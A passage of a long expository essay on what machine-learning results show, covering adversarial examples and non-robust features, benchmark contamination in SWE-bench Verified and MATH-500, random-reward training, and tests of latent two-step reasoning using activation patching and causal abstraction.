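Random guessing would get 10% on CIFAR-10. The 43.7% is the most surprising figure, because the new network was never trained on a correctly labelled picture. It could only have learned to recognise dogs from the faint patterns that the attack had added to pictures of other things. Those patterns helped it classify ordinary photographs, so they must occur in ordinary photographs of dogs too.

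### Leaks and bugs

The online journal Distill invited other researchers to test these results. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) collects six comments. Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran were sceptical at first, but both reproduced the main experiment.

The attack might also have added faint traces of ordinary, visible features. To test this, Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a linear model on the altered CIFAR-10 pictures using only features he could prove were robust. With random labels, the model got 23.5% of ordinary test images right, so robust features can account for at least part of the 63.3%. (Goh compares his figure with 88%, which appears to be the ImageNet result.) With labels changed by a fixed rule, it got only 6.81%, worse than guessing, so the 43.7% does not seem to come from leaked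 robust features.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that other adversarial examples contain nothing useful. His attack looks for a change that makes one network f output the wrong label t while ten similar networks fᵢ still output the correct label y. It does this by minimising

L(f, x, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x, y)

where L measures how far a network's output is from the given label. These attacks fooled f about 99% of the time but almost never fooled a newly trained network. Nakkiran then repeated the mislabelling experiment, moving every label on by one class. In the table, "per pixel" means that the attack had a limit on the change to each pixel, and "total" means that it had a limit on the overall change.

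| Attack | Ordinary test images given the correct label | Ordinary test images given the next label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usual, per pixel | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, per pixel | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Usual, total | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, total | 2.8% | 70.8% |

With Nakkiran's attack, the new network learned to label dogs incorrectly. He also built a task with no fragile patterns, in which a network had to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones. When 10% of the training labels were wrong and the network was trained until it fitted those too, a tiny change to an image was enough to flip its output.

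In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team replied that they had claimed only that fixing bugs would not remove the problem, because some adversarial examples exploit patterns that really predict the label. They had not meant to deny that bugs exist or to blame the data alone. They added that networks trained with the fixed rule learned the faint patterns better than the visible ones. Nakkiran's figures support this when the attack limits total change (33.2% against 27.3%) but not when it limits change per pixel (23.7% against 40.4%), so which patterns networks learn better seems to depend on the attack.

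### Other training methods

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) later challenged the word "useful", because a pattern that helps a network match pictures to labels may not help with anything else. The researchers made pictures that contained only robust or only non-robust features, and used them to train networks in four ways. One was ordinary training with labels. In the other three, which used no labels, networks learned to match altered copies of the same picture, fill in hidden patches, or remove added noise. Li and colleagues then measured how accurately a simple classifier could recognise the ten classes from what each network had learned, as a fraction of its accuracy when the network was trained on ordinary pictures.

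On CIFAR-10, robust features kept at least 79.1% of the normal accuracy under every training method, while non-robust features kept only 30.7% under the worst one. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when they had the same design. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training, not "real" features of the images.

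That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. A faint pattern could separate dogs from cats and still be of little help in filling in a missing patch of a picture. The results show that non-robust features are much less versatile than the ones people use, but not that non-robust features have nothing to do with dogs. The results also don't undermine the original accuracies, since those came from training with labels.

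Li and colleagues found stronger evidence against another of the 2019 results. Ilyas and colleagues had reported that ordinary training on pictures with only robust features produces a network that resists attack. Li and colleagues used a stronger attack and found that networks trained on such pictures had little resistance. Accuracy fell to 0.23% with one of the methods that use no labels.

### Features that share space

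A more recent explanation starts from how networks store information. In *superposition*, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions that stand for different features must overlap. If the network's internal state contains feature i with strength aᵢ along direction vᵢ, and each direction has length 1, then its reading for feature j is

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over every other feature i

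The sum, called interference, is normally small because few features are active at once. But suppose 50 unrelated features each overlap with "cat" by 0.1. An attacker who raises each of them by 0.2 adds 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1 to the reading for "cat" without adding anything that looks like a cat.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested this in small networks in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. When the networks had a separate dimension for every class, all 1,000 attacks failed. When they had fewer dimensions than classes, attacks succeeded and closely matched the changes predicted from the overlaps. Transfer of attacks between networks rose from 5% to 98% as the training data forced the networks into more similar arrangements. In image classifiers for CIFAR-10, the overlaps predicted the structure of attacks well when the network had to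 represent ten classes in two dimensions (a correlation of 0.89) but poorly when it had ten dimensions (0.16). Stevinson and colleagues therefore say that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples, but they do not claim that it is the only cause.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suspect that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They found signs that networks trained to resist attack have less superposition. However, in a full-sized image classifier they could measure superposition only indirectly, and could not change it to observe the effect. They accept the mislabelling result but explain it differently. They argue that the altered pictures contain mixtures of useful features that interfere with one another, and that a new network can learn from these mixtures.

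If this is right, fragility depends partly on the network, not only on the pattern. Stevinson and colleagues point out that the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on what it overlaps with. So a successful attack on the panda picture wouldn't prove that the network used a strange pattern to recognise the original panda.

### Real properties, artefacts and accidents

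None of these challenges explains away the 43.7% accuracy. Ordinary photographs of dogs do contain faint patterns that a network can learn from. But the test photographs came from the same collection as the training ones, so any quirk of that collection would also have helped the network, as the lettering did on the Covid X-rays. Some of the patterns may be traces of familiar shortcuts. Nakkiran suggests that an attack that makes a network classify a dog as a plane may make the picture slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky.

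Buckner connects the problem with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Call something "grue" if it is green before some future time t or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue. The puzzle is why people should expect emeralds to be green after t rather than blue. Goodman used the term *projectible* for predicates that can be carried over to new cases, such as "green", but the deepest reason he found for preferring them was that people have always used them. W. V. Quine answered that evolution shaped human senses to pick out properties that were useful to track.

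This answer gives people some reason to trust the patterns they notice, but no reason to think that all other patterns are like "grue". Quine expected mature sciences to stop relying on ordinary similarity. Buckner therefore asks whether networks might have found projectible patterns that human senses miss. Many birds, for example, have an additional type of colour receptor, and their plumage can have real and striking contrasts that most people cannot see.

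Protein folding is a possible scientific example. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the number of conceivable shapes is astronomically large. In its first competition, DeepMind's AlphaFold beat the best existing models on 40 of 43 test proteins. Later work suggested that networks do well on such problems by detecting "interaction fingerprints", complex patterns spread over the whole protein. Buckner speculates that these resemble non-robust features, since they are useful but beyond human understanding. His comparison illustrates how a pattern can become useful to science before anyone can say what it is. Proteins are also a better example than the dog pictures because the chain largely determines the fold, so a pattern in the chain could help explain it, whereas a pattern in a photograph may come from the camera or the background.

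The other possibility is that some of the patterns are *artefacts*, which Buckner defines as predictive patterns that come from the way a system processes its input. A lens flare is an artefact of the camera that indicates where a bright light is, but nobody in the scene would see a flare. Buckner's own example is a forest in Germany where sunlight flickering through the trees regularly gave him a visual migraine. The shimmering pattern he saw was a perfect sign that he was cycling through that forest, but it was not part of the forest.

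He proposes three ways to sort real properties from artefacts. Researchers could classify the patterns and trace each kind to the design choices that produce it. They could check whether very different methods find the same pattern, as Li and colleagues in effect did. Or they could intervene on the pattern and see what else changes. Medicine that stops the migraine changes nothing in the forest. But if biologists could manipulate a fingerprint to produce a chosen fold, the fingerprint would not be a mere artefact.

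The last test suits a science that aims at control, but it is too strict as a test for knowledge. A doctor can learn of an infection from a fever, even though bringing down the fever does not cure the infection. Buckner allows that the requirement may be too strong for some sciences. For knowledge, it matters more whether removing the thing itself would also remove the pattern. Without the bright light there would be no flare, so someone who understands cameras can know from the flare that there is a light just outside the picture. An artefact can be a good reason for a belief, provided that nobody mistakes it for an object in the scene.

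### Whether knowledge requires resistance to attack

Suppose a network recognises pandas by a real feature of pandas. An invisible change to the picture could still have made the network output "gibbon", and a similar change to a picture of a gibbon could have made it output "panda". Its correct output may therefore seem unsafe, meaning that it could easily have been wrong.

Vandenburgh rejects this argument because it would also rule out most human knowledge. A zoo visitor can know that an animal is a zebra, even though a mule painted with stripes would have fooled her. People learn from what others tell them, even though a good liar could have deceived them. Such deceptions matter only where someone is likely to attempt them. An altered picture is usually a remote possibility too, since someone would have to compute the change and get the picture into the system.

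According to Vandenburgh, safety therefore depends on how likely an attack is where people use the model. A laboratory that sorts its own photographs can keep attackers out, which may protect its knowledge as effectively as a more robust network would. But anyone can upload a picture to social media, and some people have a motive to fool its face recognition. If altered pictures are common there, even a correct output for an unaltered photograph is unsafe, because it is correct by environmental luck, as in the fake-barn case.

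Small changes can also occur without an attacker. Engstrom and colleagues note in their replies to the comments that sensitivity to random noise can also be a sign of non-robust features. A network may fail if a new camera or heavier image compression disturbs the pattern it uses. Vandenburgh's standard covers this case too, since it requires a model to withstand the changes that are likely where people use it.

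### What makes a reason wrong

The patterns in the mislabelling experiment are unfamiliar to people, fragile, and possibly unconnected with what makes the label correct. These properties are easy to run together. Buckner, for instance, says that "non-robust" means incomprehensible to humans, but the formal definition mentions only what an attacker can change. Other cases separate them:

| Pattern and conclusion | Can people recognise it? | Can a tiny change to the image remove it? | Would it normally be absent if the conclusion were false? |
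| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plumage contrast that only birds see, used to identify a species | No | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Hairline crack on an X-ray, used to diagnose a fracture | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lettering on an X-ray, used to diagnose Covid | Yes | No | No |
| Faint patterns in CIFAR-10, used to identify a dog | No | Yes | Unknown |

People's inability to share the bird's reason for its judgement does not make that reason any worse. That inability is a problem for users and evaluators, who cannot check a pattern they cannot perceive. But a user with other evidence that the pattern is sound can still learn from the classifier's output.

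A reason can also be fragile without being wrong. Someone could erase the crack from the image by changing a few pixels, and the bone would still be broken. But a radiologist who sees the crack in an unaltered image knows that the bone is broken and has an excellent reason to believe it. Fragility can make a belief unsafe where such changes are likely, but this is because of the surroundings rather than a fault in the reason.

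The lettering is easy to see and hard to remove unnoticed, but it is still the wrong reason because it would have been there whether or not the patient had Covid. Of the three properties, only the missing connection makes a reason wrong in itself. The causal condition is the most direct statement that a connection is required, and sensitivity provides a way to test for one.

Whether a network that uses faint patterns in CIFAR-10 is right for a good reason may well depend on the pattern. If a dog's fur produces a texture too fine for people to notice, a network that responds to it is right about the dog for a good reason. If the pattern comes from the lawn behind the dog, the network has the same fault as the sheep detector that relies on pasture, except that people cannot see the pattern it uses. Photographing the same lawns without the dogs would help to distinguish the two cases.

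## Benchmark answers recalled from training data

A model can do well on a test because the test was in its training data. Language models learn from text collected across the web, which includes many *benchmarks*, the standard sets of questions that researchers use to compare models. Researchers call the presence of benchmark questions in training data *contamination*. A contaminated model may recall an answer from its training data without doing the work that the question was meant to test. Deleting exact copies of a benchmark from the training data does not fully solve the problem. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) points out that questions also get in through blog posts, teaching materials and paraphrases.

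### SWE-bench Verified

For about a year and a half, SWE-bench Verified was a standard test of whether a model can repair software. Each of its 500 tasks comes from an issue reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code as it was before the repair, and must fix the issue. Hidden tests then check that the problem is gone and that nothing else has broken. The reference answer, called the gold patch, is the repair that human programmers originally made.

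All of the material in SWE-bench Verified is public. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, rated the risk of contamination as high. Half of the benchmark's issues date from 2020 or earlier, and nearly half come from one project, the web framework Django.

OpenAI, which released the benchmark in 2024, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how the company tested three models for recall. For each task, it gave GPT-5 the description, the gold patch and the hidden tests. GPT-5 then had 15 turns to get another model to produce details of the task. A judge model rated how much new, specific information each reply contained, and a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away. All three models could reproduce parts of the patch or the description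 for some tasks:

- Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's ID. It returned the substance of the issue and the correct repair, which replaces a `$` with `\Z` in two rules for valid usernames, with the right line numbers.
- GPT-5.2 received part of a sentence about a login function that should not query the database when the username is missing. It produced the exact condition in the gold patch, including a check for a missing password that the hint had not mentioned, but put it a few lines too early.
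- Claude Opus 4.5 received a task's ID and a short description. It quoted four lines of code that the patch had deleted, and the comment above them.

Gemini's reply is the clearest evidence that a model had learned a fix from its training data. Opus quoted lines from the code before the fix, which every tested model receives, so its reply mainly shows that the project's code was in its training data. OpenAI did not report how many of the 500 tasks each model could recall.

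Recall helps most when the hidden tests require something that the description leaves out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and a Django task shows how this can happen. Its tests require an option named exactly `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly ask for, so a model that didn't know the name could write a good fix and still fail. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned an `edit_only` option that was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2" of Django, and the option was in fact added in 4.1.

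### Flawed tests, with or without recall

A test that requires an unmentioned name is flawed even if no model has memorized the name. OpenAI looked for such flaws in a separate audit of 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on a particular implementation. One imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description.
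- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention.
- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

The 59.4% applies only to these difficult tasks. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark. That is still more than the 5–10% Brand and Denain estimated in 2025, when they reviewed 40 tasks that the leading systems had failed.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which its probes had found fewer and milder cases of recall. It withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a later audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. The best pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and a review by engineers found 249 (34.1%).

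On the first count, only 72.6% of the tasks are sound, so the best model, which passes 80.3%, must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 7.7% of the benchmark. On the engineers' count, that minimum is 14.4%. Some broken tasks are too easy because their tests miss part of what the description asks for, but the two reviews put only 4.1% and 9.4% of the tasks in that category. The model must therefore have passed at least another 4–5% of the tasks despite overly strict tests or inadequate descriptions. It may have recalled the missing details or inferred them from the project's conventions.

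### Answering half a question

A simple way to detect recall is to leave out part of the question. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of the text of each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and let it continue. It completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and gave the correct final answer to 53.6%. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, were 3.8% and 2.4%.

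In one example, a related model, Qwen2.5-7B, received only the opening words of a question, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It completed the original question, about whether 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and gave the correct answer, 7.

LiveMathBench is a set of problems released in 2025, after Qwen2.5. Given the first 60% of each problem, the mathematics model completed none of the problems and answered 2% correctly. The low accuracy is weak evidence by itself because these problems are much harder, and the model answered only 7% correctly even with the full text. The AIME, an American competition with 30 problems each year, allows a better comparison because its 2024 problems appeared before Qwen2.5 and its 2025 problems appeared after it.

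| Share of the problem shown | 2024: text completed exactly | 2024: correct answer | 2025: text completed exactly | 2025: correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | – | 13.3% | – | 16.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% | 3.3% |
| 60% | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 40% | 16.7% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% |

With the full text, the model did about equally well on the 2024 and 2025 problems. When most of the text was missing, it still answered four of the 30 problems from 2024, the same number as with the full text, but none from 2025.

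This shows that the model could recall questions, but not necessarily answers, since it could have recalled the rest of a question and then solved it. We can't tell from the written solution whether it did, because *LogitTrace* describes a model that produced a correct answer and a full explanation from a few keywords. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. It examines Qwen2.5-Math-7B during further training that rewarded incorrect answers. The model grew more confident in the correct answers to MATH-500 while getting worse at predicting the text as a whole. This did not happen on LiveMathBench, or with Llama. These results suggest that Qwen had stored at least some of the answers.

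### Training with random rewards

Contamination also affected a claim about how models learn to reason. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model attempts many problems, a program checks its final answers, and training makes the rewarded outputs more likely. In 2025, researchers reported that Qwen models improved on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random. This seemed to mean that a model could get better at reasoning without being told which answers were right.

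Wu and colleagues reproduced the gain with Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not with Llama. Part of the gain came from formatting. Before the extra training, Qwen scored 50.6% with its official chat format and 72.2% without it, so it could gain many points just by adapting to the format.

They then generated new arithmetic problems by randomly combining numbers and operations, so no answers could have been in the training data. On problems with 5 or 10 steps, rewarding correct answers steadily improved Qwen's results. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable improvement. Rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance.

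Wu and colleagues also explain how random rewards could strengthen a model's memory of an answer. A model outputs *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and each has a probability. The training method limits how far an update should change a token's probability, in their example to 20% either way. With random rewards, this limit on average pushes a probability back up if it has fallen too far and back down if it has risen too far. But a token with a probability of 0.85 cannot rise by 20%, because that would take it to 1.02 and no probability can exceed 1. Only the upward push remains, so training reinforces tokens that were already very likely, such as those of a memorized answer. Other researchers dispute this mechanism, and *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes the findings as conflicting.

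Recall cannot be the whole explanation, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found that random rewards can also help with newly generated problems. They used versions of the open model OLMo-2 saved at different points in its original training. One version from late in that training started at 13.5% and gained 26.8 percentage points on average, with four of its eight runs reaching 59.0–77.5%. The effect was erratic, since only three of the 12 versions from that stage gained more than 10 points on average, and some got worse.

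Another experiment replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. In the best run, the score on real problems still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. The training questions contained nothing to solve, so the training must have brought out an ability the model already partly had.

Random rewards can therefore bring out either an ability or memorized answers. Wu and colleagues go too far in concluding that such rewards only retrieve memorized answers, but we can't tell from a higher MATH-500 score which happened in Qwen.

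### Whether a recalled answer is knowledge

People know many things only because they remember them. Someone may know that the Battle of Hastings was in 1066 because a teacher once told them, even if they have forgotten the teacher and cannot give any evidence for the date. Philosophers generally accept that memory and the word of others can provide knowledge, as long as the source was reliable and the memory is accurate.

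The same can be true of a model. Suppose mathematicians correctly work out that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power for seven values of n greater than 1 and publish the answer. A model trained on their page then outputs "7" when given the question. This output meets the causal condition, because the facts about 2²⁴ led the mathematicians to the answer and their page led the model to it. If they checked their work and the model reliably reproduces the answer, the output is also safe, so this case is unlike the stopped clock. GPT-5.2 was in a similar position with `edit_only`, because Django's own release notes are a reliable source on what Django contains.

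A model can know an answer it recalls from training data, even if the mathematicians who worked it out deserve the credit. Similarly, a pupil knows the date of the Battle of Hastings even though the history teacher deserves most of the credit. Pritchard requires only that a person's true belief be due to a significant degree to their ability, and remembering accurately is an ability.

A more serious objection is that the model may be unable to tell reliable pages from unreliable ones. If half the pages about a question gave a wrong answer and the model happened to learn the right one, its output would be correct by luck, much like Henry's belief that he is looking at a real barn when most of the barns around him are fake. But for a well-known benchmark, most copies of an answer probably come from the official key, so a recalled answer is about as reliable as that key.

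### The answer, the fact and the ability

What a model knows also depends on what it has retained from the page. There are at least three possibilities:

- The *answer string* is the official answer as a piece of text, such as "C" or "7".
- The *proposition* is what that text means as an answer to the question, for example that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power for exactly seven values of n greater than 1.
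- The *ability* is what the test was meant to measure, in this case the ability to solve such problems. Here n must divide 24, which has eight divisors including 1, so the answer is 7.

A student who memorizes a stolen list of letters may know that the official answer to question 14 is C without knowing anything about the subject. A student who remembers the proposition knows a piece of mathematics, but may be unable to solve the next problem. Three changes to a test can help to tell these cases apart:

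| What the model relies on | Right option moved to another letter | Numbers changed | Official answer wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The answer string | Picks the old letter | Gives the old answer | Repeats the error |
| A proposition learned from the official key | Picks the right option | Gives the old answer or guesses | Repeats the error |
| A proposition learned from an independent, accurate source | Picks the right option | Gives the old answer or guesses | Gives the correct answer |
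| The ability | Picks the right option | Works out the new answer | Gives the correct answer |

**Reordered options.** Shuffling four answer options at random leaves the right one with its old letter a quarter of the time. A model that recalls only the letter is then right by luck, like someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock. It loses the other three quarters of the points it gained by recalling letters. If the model has no general preference for particular letters, a drop of 6 percentage points would suggest that it had answered 8% of the questions by letter alone.

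A related test hides one of the wrong options and asks the model to guess it. *Why machines will still not rule the world* reports that Deng and colleagues found that some commercial models could do this. Knowing the subject helps little, because the test-writer could have chosen many different wrong answers. Success is therefore good evidence that the model recalls the test item, but not that it needs this memory to answer the question correctly.

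Showing a model only the answer options, without the question, is a less conclusive test for memorization. *Too Big to Fool* (2024) compared a model deliberately trained on the test questions of MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, with a model that had never been trained on them. The comparison suggested that memorization alone does not explain how models can answer without the question. Sometimes the options contain enough information, for instance when only one is a true statement.

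**Changed numbers.** If the question uses 2³⁶ instead of 2²⁴, the correct answer changes from 7 to 8, and a model that still outputs "7" is probably repeating the old answer. The new exponent needs to change the answer. With 2³⁰ the correct answer is still 7, because 30 has eight divisors, as 24 does. A model that ignored the change and repeated the old answer would then be right only by coincidence, which is intervening luck.

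In 2026, Anthropic tested its model Claude Mythos Preview on rewritten questions from CharXiv, a test about scientific charts. *Benchmark Contamination*, a summary of that analysis, reports that most CharXiv items were in the training data. Yet the model scored 85.1% on 100 rewritten questions and 83.2% on the originals, according to *Section 6*, from the same site. The sample is too small to rule out a modest effect of recall, but most of the score clearly did not depend on it. Exposure to a test therefore does not prove that a model relied on memory. Similarly, shortcuts rather than exposure seemed to explain the models' robustness on MNLI.

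A model's success on a question with new numbers does not show how general its ability is. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) compares a model trained on three school-style mathematics questions with one trained on 10,000. The first may have to reason its way through the next question, while the second may only need to continue a familiar pattern. The second model still has an ability, but perhaps not the one the evaluator wanted to measure.

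*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) reports on a test in which a model must identify a word's meaning in a sentence. Experts corrected the official labels of 211 items, which changed 190 of GPT-5.5's answers from wrong to right and five from right to wrong. The model cannot have memorized the new labels, because they did not exist when it was trained. If it had been repeating the old ones, its score on these items would have fallen.

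The way the researchers found the errors makes this result less decisive. Experts reviewed labels that contradicted the answers of a panel of models. If the models had memorized a wrong label, their answers would have matched it, and the experts would probably not have seen the item. The 211 items are therefore likely to leave out the errors that models repeat.

The overly strict tests in SWE-bench Verified reject correct repairs, much as a wrong official answer would. A model that supplies an arbitrary name that such a test requires, such as `get_annotation`, may be recalling the official answer and not just solving the problem. It might also be able to write a good repair without that memory, and passing the test doesn't show whether it can.

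### An evaluator who is right by luck

A model that recalls a correct proposition from a reliable source is not lucky in the way that Gettier cases require, but the person who interprets its score often is.

Suppose that in early 2025 an evaluator compares Qwen2.5-Math-7B with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH-500. Qwen scores 72.2% and Llama scores 43.6%, so the evaluator concludes that Qwen is better at mathematics. The belief is justified, because MATH-500 is a standard benchmark and the evaluator has no particular reason to distrust the scores. It also seems to be true, since Wu and colleagues found signs of stronger mathematical ability in Qwen on problems they had newly generated.

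Qwen got 53.6% of the answers right from only the first 60% of each problem, which is more than Llama got right from the complete problems. If Qwen recalled most of those answers, it would have outscored Llama even if it had been worse at mathematics. The evaluator would then have falsely believed that Qwen was better at mathematics, so this is a Gettier case.

If the evaluator instead concludes that Qwen can solve 72% of new problems of the same difficulty, that belief is probably false, so it is not a Gettier case. A closer example is a researcher who saw the gains on MATH-500 in 2025 and might have concluded that random rewards can sometimes improve a model's mathematics. The results of Mao and colleagues suggest that this conclusion is true, but Qwen's score could have risen through recall alone.

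A score is evidence of ability only if a model without the ability would be less likely to get it. Evaluators can therefore learn more from evidence that would have been different if the model had relied on recall. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, notes that companies use coding scores to choose which tools to buy. He wants every leaderboard to publish its audit results, the hidden requirements of its tests, its checks for leaks, and a second score on any cleaner subset.

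Anthropic removed the SWE-bench tasks on which Claude Mythos Preview's answers showed signs of memorization, and repeated this with stricter and looser definitions of memorization. *Benchmark Contamination* reports that the model kept a substantial lead over the other models each time. The lead should have shrunk if it had come mainly from memorized answers that the filter could detect.

The strength of this evidence depends on what the filter misses. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a detection method that gives the model some extra examples from the same benchmark before each item. This usually raises the model's confidence on new material but lowers it on memorized material, so the contamination score is the share of items on which confidence falls. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) tested other detection methods on models whose contamination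 was known. Those methods detected heavily repeated items almost perfectly but did hardly better than chance on lightly contaminated ones. A filter that looks for copied code could also miss a case like `edit_only`, where the model recalls one name and writes the rest itself.

Sometimes an evaluator has no good way to rule out recall. Anthropic found that many of the images in another benchmark, MMMU-Pro, were in its training data. Anthropic could not easily write new questions of the same difficulty, so it left the results out.

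## Two-step questions, and tests that change the model's internal state

A language model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas may reach "Austin" in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. Or it may link "Dallas" directly to "Austin" because the two names often occur together in its training data. Both routes give the same answer, so a benchmark score cannot distinguish them. To tell them apart, researchers have tried choosing questions for which a direct link is unlikely, and changing the model's internal state before it answers to see whether the answer changes too.

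### Questions that leave no direct link

Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, measured how often models combine two facts without writing out the steps. They call the item in the middle, such as Texas, the *bridge entity*. They excluded other routes to the answer in several stages:

- They took pairs of linked facts from the public database Wikidata, and chose facts that are well known separately but seldom appear in combination. They left out questions where a name gives away the bridge entity, as "University of Washington" gives away the United States.
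- They searched about 4.8 billion documents and dropped every question whose starting item and answer ever appeared in the same document.
- They deleted the key information from each question, and dropped the question for any model that could still answer it. The Dallas question would become "the capital of the state containing the city is".
- They dropped replies that listed several possible answers or mentioned the bridge entity.

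A model's score is the share of the remaining questions it answers correctly, counting only those where it knows both single facts.

The document search would rule out the Dallas question, since many pages mention both Dallas and Austin. A correct answer to it is therefore no evidence that a model took two steps, though the model may still have done so rather than using a direct link.

The final set has 7,232 questions. A typical one asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year a certain person was born. The best two of the 41 models did very badly overall, but their results depended heavily on the bridge entity:

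| Bridge entity | Questions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Country | 166 | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 6,975 | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| All types | 7,232 | 8.4% | 7.6% |

The overall figures are low mainly because the bridge entity is a year in 96% of the questions. The bridge between Dallas and Austin is a US state, which is more like a country than a year, so the models of 2024 may well have been able to connect the two cities. GPT-4o scored 92.8% when it could write out the steps, so it could usually combine the facts if it first wrote down the bridge entity.

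Yang and colleagues also built a set with nearly the same mix of question types but without the filters. Models scored about three times as high on it on average, which suggests that direct links and guesses had inflated earlier results. Part of the gap may also arise because people whose names never appear near the answer tend to be obscure, and a model may be worse at combining facts about them even if it has learned each fact.

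The researchers could check the training data of one small open model, OLMo 7B. For 110 questions, the model learned both single facts and was probably not guessing. It answered 13 of the combined questions correctly at some point in its training, and in 12 of those cases it had learned the single facts first. The starting item and the answer had never appeared in the same training passage, so the model must sometimes have combined the facts.

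These percentages are a poor guide to the newest models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

### Replacing Texas with California

A language model processes a question in layers, each of which turns lists of numbers, called *activations*, into new ones. *Activation patching* replaces some of these numbers partway through. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe the method in steps that apply to the Dallas question as follows:

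1. Run the model on the same question about Oakland, and save the activations at one chosen place in the network.
2. Run the model on the Dallas question, but put the saved activations in that place.
3. Compare the answers. If "Austin" has become "Sacramento", the chosen place affects the answer and contains something that differs between the two questions.

If researchers replace everything the first layer holds about the word "Dallas", the answer will change whichever route the model uses, because the model has in effect received the Oakland question. To test for a two-step route, they have to replace the representation of the state and leave the representation of the city unchanged.

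Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. A single neuron usually serves several unrelated functions, so the researchers trained a second network to imitate the model using 30 million *features*, many of which match recognisable concepts. They traced which features influenced which, and grouped them under labels such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Then they intervened on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made the model name things other than capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from the Oakland question, the model answered "Sacramento".

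The question still contained the word "Dallas", so a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin" could not have produced that answer. But the tracing also found a direct link operating alongside the two steps. The swap does not show how much each contributed to the original answer, because strongly activated California features might overpower a direct link that had contributed before. Some swaps needed a stronger intervention to change the answer, especially when the replacement was not a US state.

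The example is good evidence that one model took two steps on one question. It is weaker evidence of how common this is, because Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried and chose their examples from those results.

### Comparing a network with a procedure

The switch to Sacramento is what one would expect if the model first finds the state and then finds its capital. The theory of *causal abstraction* defines what it would take for this description to be wholly accurate. A simple procedure H is a causal abstraction of a network N if changing a part of N always has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of H. In the notation of Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, slightly simplified:

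τ(N_{I←i}(x)) = H_{τ(I←i)}(τ(x))

On the left side, we run the network on the input x and set some of its internal variables I to the values i. The function τ translates the network's activations into the procedure's terms, such as "Texas". The equation must hold for every input and every such change.

In practice, researchers mostly use *interchange interventions*, in which they patch an activation in the network, make the same replacement in the hypothesized procedure, and compare the results. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains them with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two, stores the sum at some location, and then adds the third. Given 1, 2 and 3, the network outputs 6. The researchers then replace the value at that location with the value from a run on 4, 5 and 6. The same replacement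 in the procedure gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, so an output of 12 from the network supports the hypothesis.

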